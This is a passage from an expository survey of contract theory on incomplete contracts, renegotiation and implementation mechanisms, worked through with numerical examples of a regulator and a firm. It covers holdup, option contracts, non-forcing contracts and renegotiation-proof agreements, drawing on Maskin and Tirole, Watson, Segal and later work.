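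A ban on overstatement would also help a regulator limited to short-term contracts. In the earlier example with costs of 2 and 4 per unit, the regulator had to distort output to stop high-cost firms from taking the first payment and leaving. If a firm had to demonstrate low costs before collecting that payment, the regulator could drop this distortion, and consumers would gain 39 over the two periods instead of 38.5. This is less than the 40 available under full commitment, because a low-cost firm could still claim high costs.

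Skills are harder to show than goods. Yoshihara and Yamada give the example of fisheries, where people can overstate their skill as well as understate it, because nobody can demonstrate it before production. The planner in their model therefore lets workers choose their own hours and divides whatever they produce, without assigning work or promising output in advance. This makes the outcome always feasible, but the planner may never learn who was skilled. If two crews fish for 5 hours each and land 30 tonnes between them, each may have caught 3 tonnes an hour, or one may have caught 5 and the other 1.

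Some choice rules cannot be implemented when the planner does not know everyone's skills. Yoshihara and Yamada find that a rule must be monotonic, as it must when the planner knows the skills, and must also meet a condition on how it responds to skills that nobody is using. They describe one rule, the maximal workfare solution, that fails this second condition when output is proportional to work. The planner could then implement it if they knew everyone's skills, but not otherwise, at least with standard mechanisms.

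A regulator that pays only for measured results is in a similar position to this planner, since it never has to enforce a promise the firm cannot keep. Congress did the opposite in 1970, when it ordered a cut in car emissions that might have been impossible.

### Contracts that list payoffs

An agreement may require only feasible actions and still leave out the best one. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* observes that the mandates of government agencies barely mention events that could change the feasible options. Economists who blamed such gaps on unforeseen events still assumed that the parties could work out the expected return on an investment, which requires some idea of the possible payoffs. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties with this knowledge can write a contract about payoffs without knowing the actions, and fill in the physical details later.

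In the simplest case, a regulator will need some service worth 20, but nobody can yet say what it will be. Any other service would be worth nothing. The contract lets the firm describe a service later, which the regulator either accepts for 20 or rejects and pays nothing. The firm does best by describing the right service, and the parties can share the gain through a payment at signing. The contract works only if they cannot renegotiate, as with the price of 19 in the earlier investment example.

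When several actions may be possible, the contract refers to them by number and states the payoffs that the contract is meant to produce. Once the state is known, one party announces which actions are feasible, what each is worth to both sides, and which physical action each number stands for. The other party can accept this account or challenge it. If it is challenged, the first party immediately pays a large penalty, but if the challenge fails, the challenger pays an even larger one.

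A waste licence may be signed before chemists invent the best method of disposal. If the firm later leaves the new method off its list, the regulator can point it out, because Maskin and Tirole assume that a court can verify whether a method is feasible once somebody describes it. The firm might instead list the method but claim that using it would earn a profit of only 4, when the true figure is 9. The regulator can then offer the firm a choice between using the method and receiving 5 without using it. A firm that would earn 9 uses the method, which exposes its lie, while a truthful firm takes the 5 and the regulator pays the penalty for a false challenge. If the regulator disputes the firm's claim about the regulator's own payoff, the firm can test the regulator in the same way.

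Maskin and Tirole add an opening round in which one party proposes a single action and the other either accepts it or pays a small fee to start the full procedure. In equilibrium, the first proposal is good enough to accept, so the parties describe only one action and never use the full procedure. Maskin and Tirole also point out that regulatory hearings are a kind of message game, and that people do not find them especially complex.

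Under their irrelevance theorem, parties who cannot describe the actions in advance can, without renegotiation, reach the same payoffs as parties who can. Both must know the probabilities of the possible payoffs when they sign, and both must learn the state later. They must also be able to describe in advance a fallback, such as no trade, that will always be possible. The contract must be welfare-neutral, meaning that it treats two states alike if they differ only in ways that do not affect what the parties want.

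Welfare-neutrality is a problem when the parties want to reward effort. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, one party works or shirks, and its choice determines which pair of actions becomes available. The table gives both parties' payoffs, including the cost of working, with the first party as a firm and the other as a regulator.

| | First action: regulator, firm | Second action: regulator, firm |
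|---|---|---|
| Firm has worked | 3, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Firm has shirked | 0, 2 | 2, 5 |

A contract that can name the actions can prescribe the second action after work and the first after shirking. The firm then gets 4 by working and 2 by shirking, so it works. A contract that can refer only to payoffs cannot distinguish the two situations, because in both the regulator prefers the second action by 2 and the firm prefers it by 3. They will therefore play any mechanism the same way in both situations, and the firm gains 1 by shirking, whichever action results.

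Maskin and Tirole conclude that the parties must describe such signs of effort in advance. This matters for regulation because suspending the 1975 car standards depended partly on whether manufacturers had made good faith efforts. By the deadline, past effort may no longer affect what either side wants, and a mechanism based on payoffs could not then get the parties to reveal it.

### When there are too many possible trades

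Being unable to name an action can do more damage when the parties can renegotiate. The earlier investment example, in which the regulator received the benefit, cannot show this because even a contract that names the service fails in that case.

Suppose instead that the investment lowers the firm's own costs. A process is worth 30 to the regulator and costs the firm 20 to run, or 10 if the firm has invested 7 beforehand. Without a contract, they split the gain equally, so the firm gets 5 if it has not invested and 10 if it has. The extra 5 does not cover the 7 it invested. A contract that names the process and fixes a price of 25 would give the firm the whole saving of 10, so it would invest. The parties would have nothing to renegotiate, because running the process is efficient whether or not the firm invests.

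Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, studied parties who know that only one of many possible trades will be efficient, but not which one. He proved that as the number of possible trades grows, even the best long-term contract becomes no better than waiting to sign until the efficient trade is known.

An invented example with ten processes shows why. One of them, equally likely to be any of the ten, will turn out to be the right one, with the value and costs above. Each of the other nine costs exactly what it is worth to the regulator, from 20.5 for the plainest to 24.5 for the most lavish, in steps of 0.5. If the contract orders a wrong process at price *r*, the parties bargain their way to the right one and split the gain. The firm ends up with

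*r* + (*G* − *v* − *c*)/2

Here *G* is the gain from the right process, which is 20 if the firm has invested and 10 if it has not. The value and cost of the process that the contract ordered are *v* and *c*. The formula also holds if the contract ordered the right process. Only the sum of *v* and *c* matters, and a higher sum leaves the firm worse off, because the regulator wants more compensation for giving up a valuable process and the firm will pay more to escape a costly one.

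For the nine wrong processes, the sums run from 41 to 49. For the right process, the sum is 40 if the firm has invested and 50 if it has not. All ten sums therefore run from 40 to 49 if the firm has invested, and from 41 to 50 if it has not. Investing lowers the sum at each place in the ranking by only 1, so a firm that has not invested can easily imitate one that has by treating each process as if it were the one that would have held the same place had the firm invested.

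No contract can then reward the firm more than 5.5 for investing, by the reasoning of Maskin and Moore's first theorem. Half the increase in *G* contributes 5, and half the difference between the sums contributes 0.5. With *n* processes spaced evenly in the same way, the limit is 5 + 5/*n*.

| Possible processes | Largest reward for investing | Does the firm invest at a cost of 7? |
|---|---|---|
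| 1 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 7.50 | Yes |
| 3 | 6.67 | No |
| 10 | 5.50 | No |
| 100 | 5.05 | No |
| *No contract* | 5 | No |

A simple option contract that lets the regulator order any process at a price of 25 reaches these limits. With ten processes, a regulator that orders the right one gets 30 − 25 = 5. If the firm has invested, the regulator can do better by ordering the most lavish process, which is worth 24.5, and then offering to switch. Switching creates a gain of 20, and the regulator's half raises its payoff from −0.5 to 9.5. The firm gets 10.5 instead of 15. If the firm has not invested, doing this would give the regulator only 4.5, so it orders the right process and the firm gets 5. The firm's reward for investing is therefore 5.5.

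### What the two sides disagreed about

Maskin and Tirole had anticipated that renegotiation would cause trouble, and offered two theorems about it. In one, a party whose challenge fails pays the other a fine decided by a lottery, much like the earlier coin toss. They set the lottery so that it hurts the challenger but is worth nothing to the recipient, who therefore has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. If the parties dislike risk and can stake any amount, these lotteries make the efficient outcome possible even in Segal's model.

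The other theorem does not require the parties to dislike risk. Maskin and Tirole prove that being unable to describe the actions does no harm beyond that done by renegotiation, if two main conditions hold. First, any feasible action could have turned out to have the payoffs of any other. Second, the contract treats two states alike if renegotiating from each default would require the same side payments in both.

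Hart and Moore consider these conditions too restrictive. In their counterexample, the parties already know at signing which trade will be efficient. If they can describe it, they agree on a fixed price, and the seller has the full incentive to cut costs. If they can't, they are no better off than parties who don't know which trade it will be. In the example with ten processes, the reward for investing would fall from 10 to 5.5 only because nobody could describe the right process.

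The two sides agree that the parties need not describe actions in advance if Maskin and Tirole's assumptions hold and the parties can rule out renegotiation. They disagree about whether those assumptions remain reasonable when the parties can renegotiate. Maskin and Tirole concede that being unable to describe actions is then more likely to matter, because the parties can no longer use the threat of a wasteful outcome to find out the state. But they deny that this justifies studying only simple contracts, since it does not show that simple contracts are best. Segal's limits are probably closer to the truth than the lotteries for a regulator and a large company, since neither may mind risk very much.

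Lyon and Rasmusen (2001), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation in Complex Environments*, argue that Hart and Moore implicitly let one party extort money by threatening an action that would hurt both. They show that without this assumption, a simple option for the buyer is enough, however many possible trades there are. In the ten-process example, the firm could refuse to pay the regulator to switch. If the regulator has not yet committed itself to the lavish process, it would get −0.5 from that process and 5 from the right one, so it orders the right one and the firm earns the full 10 for investing.

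*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* models renegotiation as a series of offers that can continue indefinitely. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other has an option, which never expires, to trade on those terms. The bargaining can then end in more than one way, so the parties can expect it to go badly for anyone who failed to invest. An efficient equilibrium generally exists, but the parties may also end up in an inefficient one. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, uses the term partial implementation when some, but not necessarily all, of a mechanism's equilibria produce the right outcome.

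### How a new option changes old terms

A new action can affect an agreement even if nobody takes it, because it changes what the parties will settle on when they bargain from the default outcome. In the original investment example, the values are 10 and 20, the cost is 7 and the parties split the gain equally. Suppose another supplier appears, whose service would be worth 12 to the regulator after paying for it. If the firm has invested, the regulator gains only 8 by choosing the firm's service over the alternative, and the firm gets half of that. If the firm has not invested, the regulator uses the other supplier.

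| What changes after signing | Firm's share without investing | Firm's share after investing | Reward for investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The regulator finds an alternative worth 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The improved service becomes worth 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

In the last case, the firm invests without any contract. It doesn't have to know what discovery will make the improved service more valuable, or even be sure that there will be one. If it puts the chance of the higher value at *q*, it expects a reward of 5 + 5*q*, which covers the investment if *q* is at least 40%. The parties in Maskin and Tirole's model have this kind of foresight, since they can estimate payoffs without being able to describe the actions that will produce them.

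The alternative supplier's effect on the investment depends on how the parties bargain. The table assumes that they split whatever they gain over using the alternative, which leaves the firm with 4. They might instead split the full 20 equally unless the regulator would do better with the alternative. Since the alternative is worth 12, the regulator would insist on 12 and leave the firm with 8. The firm would still get nothing without investing, so it would invest. Competition from the same supplier can therefore either discourage or encourage the investment.

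A new option can also break a contract that used to work. The contract with a third party relied on a fine of 12.5 for a regulator that challenged the firm's claim instead of paying 20, though any fine between 10 and 15 would have worked. Once an alternative worth 12 becomes available, a regulator that challenges an honest firm can negotiate a payoff of 16 before the fine. That leaves it with 3.5, whereas accepting the claim would leave it with nothing, so it challenges the firm, which gets only 4 for an investment of 7.

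The fine would now have to be between 16 and 21, so no single fine works both with and without the alternative. The parties could write two fines into the contract if a court could verify whether the alternative exists and what it is worth. Otherwise they would need a further mechanism to find this out, even though their contract never mentioned another supplier.

### Small doubts and real players

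These mechanisms also assume that both parties know the state for certain, that each knows the other knows it, and so on. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg, Holden and colleagues, 2012) showed that very small doubts about the state can stop Moore and Repullo's mechanism from bringing out the truth, even approximately. More generally, if a mechanism with several stages implements a rule that is not monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt about the state will create an additional equilibrium with a bad outcome.

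The problem arises because a party with slight doubts will take the other's announcement as evidence. Suppose the service in the contract with the third party, without the alternative supplier, is equally likely to be worth 20 or 10. The firm judges the value correctly 99.9% of the time and the regulator 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the firm always tells the truth, a regulator that thought the service was worth 10 but hears the firm say 20 should conclude that its own judgment was probably wrong. It now puts the chance of the higher value at about 91% and the expected value at about 19.1. Accepting the claim costs it 0.9, while a challenge would cost it about 2.95, so it accepts. But then the firm can always say 20 without being challenged, so it no longer has any reason to tell the truth.

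Aghion, Fehr, Holden and colleagues (2018) tested a mechanism of Moore and Repullo's type in the laboratory, in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. Participants traded a good as buyers and sellers, knowing its value in one version and being slightly uncertain about it in another. Buyers often lied about the value even when both sides knew it, because they did not trust sellers to respond rationally and so expected to earn more by lying. With slight uncertainty, lying became more frequent and more persistent.

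Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines meant to deter lying led participants to retaliate against partners who had rightly challenged them. Maskin and Tirole's mechanism could suffer from the same problem. In the waste example, a firm caught lying about its profit of 9 could take the 5 out of spite. This would cost the firm 4, but the challenge would fail and the regulator would pay the heavier penalty. A regulator that expected this would not challenge the lie.

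Fehr and colleagues used their results to design a mechanism that allows for retaliation, and it achieved high rates of truth-telling and efficiency. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (2023), Chen, Holden, Kunimoto and colleagues developed a two-stage mechanism in which both parties report the state at the same time. They proved that it still works when the parties have small doubts about the state. In their experiment, it was also effective at getting participants to tell the truth, with or without such doubts, and it could induce efficient investment when both sides had to invest.

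## When renegotiation happens and who carries out the action, 1988 to 2012

In Maskin and Moore's theory, the parties can always bargain after playing the mechanism, the bargaining takes no time, and a court carries out the result. In the example of a firm that improves a service for a regulator, these assumptions limit the firm's reward to half of the value it adds. In practice, bargaining takes time, and a contract may be able to control how it runs. The regulator or the firm also usually carries out the final action, and a court deals only with the payments afterwards. Each of these differences can change what the parties can secure.

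### How fast a payoff can follow the state

Segal and Whinston (2002), in *The Mirrlees Approach to Mechanism Design with Renegotiation*, turned Maskin and Moore's incentive conditions into a rule for states that vary continuously. When both parties are risk-neutral and bargaining is efficient, their payoffs sum to a fixed total in each state. As the state changes, a party's payoff can then change only as fast as it would under some default outcome the contract can name.

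The rule follows from comparing two states, θ and φ. In state θ, the regulator gets *R*(θ) when both sides play honestly and *r*(*a*, θ) when it bargains from default *a*. The default *a* results when the regulator plays as if the state were θ and the firm as if it were φ.

- In state φ, the regulator must not gain by playing as if the state were θ, so *R*(φ) ≥ *r*(*a*, φ).
- In state θ, the firm must not gain by playing as if the state were φ. Whatever the firm fails to gain stays with the regulator, so *R*(θ) ≤ *r*(*a*, θ).

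Subtracting the second line from the first gives *R*(φ) − *R*(θ) ≥ *r*(*a*, φ) − *r*(*a*, θ), so the regulator's payoff increases at least as much from θ to φ as it would under the fixed default *a*. If the regulator plays as if the state were φ and the firm as if it were θ, the same steps give an upper limit on the increase.

Suppose a service costs the firm 4 and is worth *v* to the regulator, where *v* is always more than 4, and the two sides split any gain from bargaining equally. The contract can fix a payment *t* and the chance *x* that the firm delivers if they do not renegotiate. The regulator then ends up with

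*xv* + (1 − *x*)(*v* − 4)/2 − *t*

When *v* rises by one unit, the regulator's payoff rises by (1 + *x*)/2, which is one half if *x* is 0 and one if *x* is 1. Any contract therefore gives the regulator between half and all of an extra unit of value, and the firm gets the rest, which is at most half. Maskin and Moore found the same limit.

The limits come from the defaults that can be written into the contract, but the parties can later bargain over anything that has become possible. Suppose that after the contract is signed, somebody invents a version of the service that is worth 2*v* and costs the same. An extra unit of *v* is now worth 2 to the parties together, and the regulator gets 1 + *x*/2, which is between half and three quarters of the total. It can no longer secure the whole return on its efforts to raise *v*, because the contract guarantees only the old version.

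If the invention is instead worth 30 whatever *v* is, raising *v* is useless. The regulator still gains *x*/2 from each extra unit, because a more valuable old service strengthens its position in the talks about switching. A contract that guarantees the old technology can therefore reward people for improving a service that nobody will use.

### Fixed terms and options

The simplest contract sets a single default, *x*, that applies in every state. This is often enough to get one party to invest, because the investor cares about its average return across the states, and a suitable *x* can produce any average within the limits.

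An option lets one side choose the default after it has learned the state. In the example, the choice might be between delivery at a price of 9 and no contract. If the regulator holds the option, it compares *v* − 9 with (*v* − 4)/2. It bargains when *v* is below 14, keeping half of each extra unit of value, and takes delivery when *v* is above 14, keeping all of it. If the firm holds the option, it prefers delivery when *v* is below 14 and bargaining when *v* is above, so the regulator keeps all of each extra unit below 14 and half above. An option held by the regulator can only make the regulator's share of each extra unit rise with *v*, and one held by the firm can only make it fall. If the parties want the share to rise and then fall, both need a choice.

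Options also work only if the court can observe enough about what each party did. In Hart and Moore's 1988 model, as Watson describes it, the court can observe whether delivery happened but not which side prevented it, and investment ends up too low. Nöldeke and Schmidt showed in 1995 that this problem disappears if the court can verify each party's actions, because the payment can then depend on whether the firm chose to deliver.

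### A quantity that is right on average

Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, found that a contract for a fixed quantity can give a firm enough reason to make a worthwhile investment, even when everyone expects to change the quantity later. Suppose a regulator will need either 4 or 8 units of a service, with equal probability. Before anyone knows which, the firm can spend 5.5 to lower its cost by 1 per unit. The investment is worthwhile because it saves 6 on average. The table below shows how much of the saving the firm keeps if a court will enforce the contracted quantity and the parties split the gains from changing it equally.

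| Contracted quantity | Firm's gain if 4 units are needed | Firm's gain if 8 units are needed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| *Total saving* | 4 | 8 | 6 |

With a contract for 6 units, the firm gains too little from cutting its costs when the regulator needs 8, because it must share the saving on the extra 2. When the regulator needs only 4, the firm gains too much, because lower costs make its right to deliver 6 units more valuable. Edlin and Reichelstein call the first effect a holdup tax and the second a breach subsidy. The two cancel out when the contract is for 6 units, the expected need. With a contract for 8, the firm would spend as much as 7 to save 6.

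The parties don't have to know how much bargaining power each will have when they renegotiate. A firm with all the bargaining power would gain 4 or 8, and a firm with none would gain 6 in both cases, so its average gain is 6 either way. The same quantity also works for a regulator that can invest to raise its own value by 1 per unit. Edlin and Reichelstein prove that one quantity can work for both sides if investment changes each unit's cost or value by the same amount.

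Expectation damages, the remedy courts usually award for breach, work less well. They leave the injured party as well off as if the other had performed. If the regulator needs only 4 units, it cancels the rest and pays the firm's lost profit, so the firm gets its full saving on every contracted unit. The quantity that gives the firm the right incentive is then 5⅓. But the regulator gets no such subsidy when it breaches, so its average gain from its own investment is only 5⅓ instead of 6, and it may invest too little.

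The method is harder to apply to a single plant or licence. Edlin and Reichelstein admit that the balancing contract might have to order half a table, which nobody will ever want. They suggest that the contract could instead require full delivery if some verifiable event occurs and none if it doesn't. The event can be unrelated to the service, as long as it has the right probability.

None of this helps when the firm's investment benefits the regulator instead of lowering the firm's own costs. The firm's reward then comes entirely from bargaining, and a larger guaranteed quantity reduces that reward.

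### Who makes the last offer

The calculation is even simpler under Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey's 1994 proposal, in which the contract assigns all the bargaining power to one side. In the example, suppose the firm can make the regulator a final offer. The firm then keeps everything the parties gain by changing the quantity, so its return on its own investment is exactly 4 or 8. The regulator gets only what the contract guarantees. If the contract guarantees 6 units, the regulator's average return is also 6, and both sides invest efficiently.

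Edlin and Reichelstein doubt that the offer would be final. A court that orders 5 units when 7 would be efficient will generally not stop the parties from trading 2 more. A regulator will therefore accept an offer that gives it nothing extra only if it is certain that no better offer will follow. Edlin and Reichelstein also point out that Aghion and colleagues rely on penalties to make the bargaining go as planned, and that a court might refuse to enforce them. A contract for the expected quantity is less exposed to this problem, since it works for any division of the gains that stays the same in every state.

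### Time that nobody can give back

Parties who renegotiate can cancel a fine or grant a licence that was refused, but they can't recover lost time. In *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992) used this fact to make contracts work that would fail if renegotiation were instant.

They begin with an example from Tirole, given here in figures ten times larger. A firm must spend 12 to supply a service that will be worth either 10 or 20, with equal probability. A fixed price of 14 would cover the cost, but the buyer, here a regulator, will not pay 14 if the service is worth only 10. If the contract could make the price depend on the service's value, prices of 9 and 17 would average 13, which would cover the cost.

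Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that if renegotiation is instant, only a single fixed price is renegotiation-proof. Every stage of a renegotiation-proof contract must then lead to a sale. The regulator always wants a lower price and the firm a higher one, so no one can infer the value from their choices. This test is stricter than Maskin and Moore's, which allows a refusal to lead to bargaining whose result depends on the value.

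Suppose instead that agreeing on new terms takes one period, and that a one-period delay leaves only a fifth of the gain from trade. The regulator states the value. If it says 20, it pays 17. If it says 10, the firm can accept 9 or challenge the claim. After a challenge, the regulator can pay 17.5 immediately or wait one period and pay 9.

| After the regulator says 10 | Service worth 20 | Service worth 10 |
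|---|---|---|
| Regulator's payoff if challenged and pays 17.5 now | 2.5 | −7.5 |
| Regulator's payoff if challenged and waits | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Firm's payoff from challenging | 17.5 | 1.8 |
| Firm's payoff from accepting | 9 | 9 |

If the service is worth 20 and the regulator lies, the firm challenges it and the regulator gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by telling the truth. If the service is worth 10, the firm accepts the regulator's claim, because a challenge would only delay its payment. The parties cannot avoid the delay by negotiating, because the talks would take just as long.

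Rubinstein and Wolinsky prove that parties can implement any price rule in this way if both always gain from the sale and the price never falls when either side's valuation rises. Their procedure can run over many periods, so each period can be much less costly than in the example.

A legal duty to hold a public consultation before amending a licence might provide the necessary delay, but only if it binds in practice. If officials and the firm can informally agree on new terms in an afternoon and begin acting on them, there is no delay and the threat disappears.

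### When a party has to act for itself

In the original investment example, the regulator tried to bargain the price down by refusing to pay 19 for a service worth 20. This works because the refusal is only a message, and the parties still have time to talk before anything becomes final.

Watson observes that parties often refuse by not acting. Suppose the regulator has to use the service on a particular day or not at all. When the day comes, it will take a service worth 20 for 19, because it would otherwise get nothing and there would be no time left to bargain. Both sides know this in advance, so the regulator can't get a lower price by threatening earlier to refuse. If the service is worth only 10, the regulator would not use it at 19, so they agree on a lower price beforehand and the firm gets 5. Investing therefore earns the firm an extra 14 instead of an extra 5, so it spends the 7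 that the investment costs.

Watson makes this point in the 2003 version of his paper against Che and Hausch (1999), who found that a contract might not make the parties better off for investments of this kind. He agrees with them if the firm performs the final act. Delivery costs the firm practically the same whether or not it has invested, so its decision to deliver cannot usefully depend on the value.

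His main example is a building supplier that hires an agency to prepare an advertisement for a trade show. A successful advertisement is worth 5 to the supplier and 3 to the agency, which will attract new clients. An unsuccessful one is worth nothing to either. A contract can set how much more the supplier pays after a success than after a failure, but the limits on that difference depend on who acts and when the parties can talk.

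| Arrangement | Possible extra payment | Supplier's largest gain from success | Agency's largest gain from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court carries out the decision, and the parties can talk until then | 0 to 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Supplier decides by acting, and the parties can talk until then | 0 to 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Parties can talk only before they play the mechanism | −3 to 5 | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the supplier can refuse a successful advertisement and bargain for half of the total of 8, so it will pay at most 1 of the 5 that the advertisement brings it. In the second row, it can threaten not to use the advertisement, but on the day of the show it will use it if the extra payment is below 5. If success requires the agency to invest 6, the agency will do so in the second row but not the first. If the supplier had to make that investment instead, it would do so only under the conditions in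 the third row.

Watson argues that economists who let a court carry out the action have unknowingly restricted themselves to what he calls forcing contracts. These penalize every action except one, so the party does the same thing in every state. The contract in the second row instead attaches a price to each action and lets the supplier choose.

Even when a party to the contract chooses the action, there may be no contract that gets the firm to invest. Watson shows this in a case like Segal's, in which the firm can invest to reduce its own costs and the regulator chooses the action. Efficiency requires the first action if the firm has invested and the second if it has not. Leaving payments aside, the regulator prefers the second action to the first by 12 if the firm has invested and by 10 if it has not. If the second action costs the regulator between 10 and 12 more than the first, it chooses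 the second after investment and the first otherwise, which is the reverse of what efficiency requires.

Buzard and Watson extended this work in 2012 in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Holdup*. They found that efficient investment is much easier to obtain when one party invests and the other carries out the final action than when the same party does both.

### Serrano's objection

Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, defends Maskin and Moore with the same advertising example. He questions whether Watson's second row is a separate case. If the agency decides whether to hand over the advertisement, the contract can set any extra payment from −3 to 0. This range and the 0 to 5 available when the supplier decides together cover everything in the third row. Serrano also argues that Watson has not shown what is possible with renegotiation, because his contracts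 never use it.

Serrano's other objection is that the supplier's choice may depend on what it expects the agency to do. The two sides can start talking well before the chance to use the advertisement expires. Suppose the supplier at first declines a successful advertisement priced at 3. In the talks that follow, each side can be tough or soft. If the supplier is soft, it pays 3 and keeps 2. If it is tough and the agency is soft, they split the 8 and the supplier gets 4. If both are tough, neither gets anything.

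The talks can then end in two ways whenever the price is above 1, which is the range Watson had added to Maskin and Moore's. A supplier that expects a tough agency takes the advertisement immediately, as Watson predicts, but one that expects a soft agency holds out for 4. The contract may still produce the intended outcome, but the parties cannot be sure of this.

In the 2005 version of his paper, Watson replies that the technology determines who acts, and the parties cannot always change it. An agency cannot set up a display on the supplier's stand if only the supplier has access to it. He accepts that the third row applies if the parties are free to reassign the action. He says his own model does not have the extra equilibria, because its talks end before the time to act. But he concedes that they may matter when the talks can overlap with the time to act, for example when a party can put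 off the action to prolong the talks and a court cannot tell which side caused the delay.

In the 2003 version, Watson claimed to refute Maskin and Moore's approach in a wide range of settings, but by 2005 he presented his results as a reason to describe the available actions more carefully. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the facts of a given licence: who performs the decisive act, whether someone else could do it, and how late the parties can still renegotiate.

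### Acts that can and cannot be undone

On the day of the trade show, the supplier either uses the advertisement or doesn't, and nobody can reverse the choice. A regulator, however, can suspend a plant today and let it run again tomorrow. In 2003 Watson argued that this does not bring back the problem of bargaining after a refusal, because a long-term contract can set a payment for each period. A day on which the plant stood idle can't be recovered, so each day's choice becomes final when the day ends. If the regulator pays for each day's output that it takes, it faces every morning the kind of choice the supplier faced once. The problem returns if the parties can sign only short-term contracts. Watson was more cautious in 2005, when he relied on a model with a limited number of periods and described his results for an endless relationship as preliminary.

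Publishing a design cannot be undone, but a party that holds it back can still publish it later. Suppose a regulator may publish a firm's design for a fee of 19, and publication is worth 20 to the public. The regulator can delay publication and ask for a lower fee, because it loses little by waiting. By Watson's reasoning, the fee is secure only if the design will lose its value by a known date.

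The outcome is different if the firm controls publication and the design is dangerous. Suppose publishing would earn the firm 2 and do harm worth 30 to the public. If the parties negotiate first and split the gain equally, the regulator pays the firm 16 to keep the design secret. If the firm publishes before anyone recognizes the danger, as could happen with the weights of an AI model (the numbers that determine how it behaves), it is too late for the regulator to pay for secrecy. An agreement about publication therefore has to take effect before the firm publishes, whereas the parties can still change the terms of a suspended licence as they learn more.

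## Unknown technologies, hard evidence and weak commitment, 2012 to 2026

Watson and Serrano, like Maskin and Moore, assume that both parties know the state by the time they bargain. This is often untrue when the technology is new. The firm may know things about its process that the regulator does not, and for years neither may know whether the process is harmful. Theorists have more recently studied which agreements are renegotiation-proof in these conditions, and their answers depend partly on how they define renegotiation.

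### Agreements that survive any talks

Neeman and Pavlov use the strictest test. There must be no change that both parties would accept after playing the mechanism, and both must want to play it as intended however later talks might go. If both know the state, the only two-party agreements that pass are budget-balanced Groves allocations, in which each party receives the full change in total gain that results from its own preferences, and no money enters or leaves the agreement.

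To see why, suppose that only the regulator's valuation differs between two states, and that the regulator plays as if the second state held while the firm plays as if the first did. If the first state actually holds, the regulator is deviating. It may turn out to have all the bargaining power, so the default that results from this play must itself give the firm at least its intended payoff in the first state. If the second state holds, the firm is deviating, so the default must give the regulator at least its intended payoff in that state, which leaves the firm no more than its own intended payoff there. The firm's intended payoff therefore cannot be higher in the first state than in the second. Swapping the states gives the reverse, so the two payoffs must be equal.

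In the earlier example of a firm that improves a service from 10 to 20, only the regulator's valuation changes. The firm's reward for investing must then be zero, whereas it could be as much as 5 when everyone knew that the parties would split gains equally. An investment that lowers the firm's own costs is rewarded much better, because the firm keeps the whole saving under a fixed price.

Sometimes no agreement is renegotiation-proof. Suppose the service is worth 10 or 20 to the regulator and costs the firm 5 or 15. The regulator's payoff can depend only on its valuation, and the firm's only on its cost. The gains in the best and worst cases must therefore add up to the same total as those in the two middle cases. But the best and worst cases give 15 and 0, for a total of 15, while the middle cases give 5 each, for a total of 10.

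With three or more parties who know the state, every efficient outcome is renegotiation-proof. If each party knows only its own preferences, and these are unrelated to the others' preferences, a weaker form of the restriction applies, under which each party must receive the full effect of its preferences on average.

### Offers that would not last

An agreement fails this test if any improvement on it exists, even one that the parties would immediately renegotiate. Gretschko and Wambach object to this in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment*. In their model, one side, here the regulator, makes all the offers and can propose new terms as often as it likes at no cost. The firm can always keep its existing contract.

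They look at positions, each made up of the firm's current contract and the regulator's belief about the firm. A set of positions is renegotiation-proof if it meets two conditions:

- From any position outside the set, the regulator can make an offer that leads into the set and leaves it no worse off.
- From a position inside the set, no offer that leads to other positions in the set makes the regulator strictly better off.

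If the firm's private information can take only a few separate values and does not directly affect what the regulator gets from a contract, only efficient contracts survive renegotiation. In the earlier example of a firm with a unit cost of 2 or 4, the regulator would raise a high-cost firm's output from 4 to 6 as soon as the firm had chosen its contract. Consumers would gain 19 instead of 20, even in a single period. Strulovici (2017) reached the same result for a specific procedure with no final round, as bargaining friction disappears. Inefficient contracts can survive if the private information directly affects what the regulator gets, as information about how dangerous the firm's plant is would.

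They can also survive if the information can take any value in a range. Gretschko and Wambach's example of a seller and a buyer also fits a regulator that sells a firm the right to run a plant at scale *q*. Each unit of scale is worth θ to the firm. Only the firm knows θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. The plant does harm of *q*²/2, so the efficient scale is θ. The regulator wants to maximize the fee minus the harm.

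| Arrangement | Regulator's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Regulator knows θ | 1.167 |
| Firm alone knows θ, full commitment | 0.667 |
| Firm alone knows θ, renegotiation at any time | 0.577 |
| Every firm gets its efficient scale | 0.5 |

The best lasting contracts sort firms into groups. Firms with θ between 1 and about 1.63 get a scale of 1 for a fee of 1. Those between 1.63 and 1.87 get a scale of 1.63 for a fee of 2.03, and the groups become narrower as θ rises. Only the firm with the lowest θ in each group gets its efficient scale. The regulator could offer every firm its efficient scale, but the fees needed to make each firm choose the right one would leave the whole gain with the firms. The regulator earns 0.5 from each firm in the first group either way, so it has no reason to reopen the contract.

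This result is fragile. A regulator that cared even slightly about the firms' profits would reopen the agreement, and so would one that faced discrete values of θ, however close together. But if θ rose in steps of 0.01, replacing the first group's contract would gain the regulator only about 0.0016 per firm on average, so a small cost of renegotiating would prevent this.

The same method reproduces an old result about durable goods, which also applies to licences. If every firm would gain more from a licence than the harm it does, the regulator cannot charge more than the firm that values the licence least would pay, because everyone expects the fee to fall eventually. If some firms would gain less than the harm, the regulator can keep to the fee it would charge with full commitment. A fixed limit on the number of offers would also restore the regulator's power, because a regulator allowed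 ten free offers, for example, could pass up nine and then make the one it wanted.

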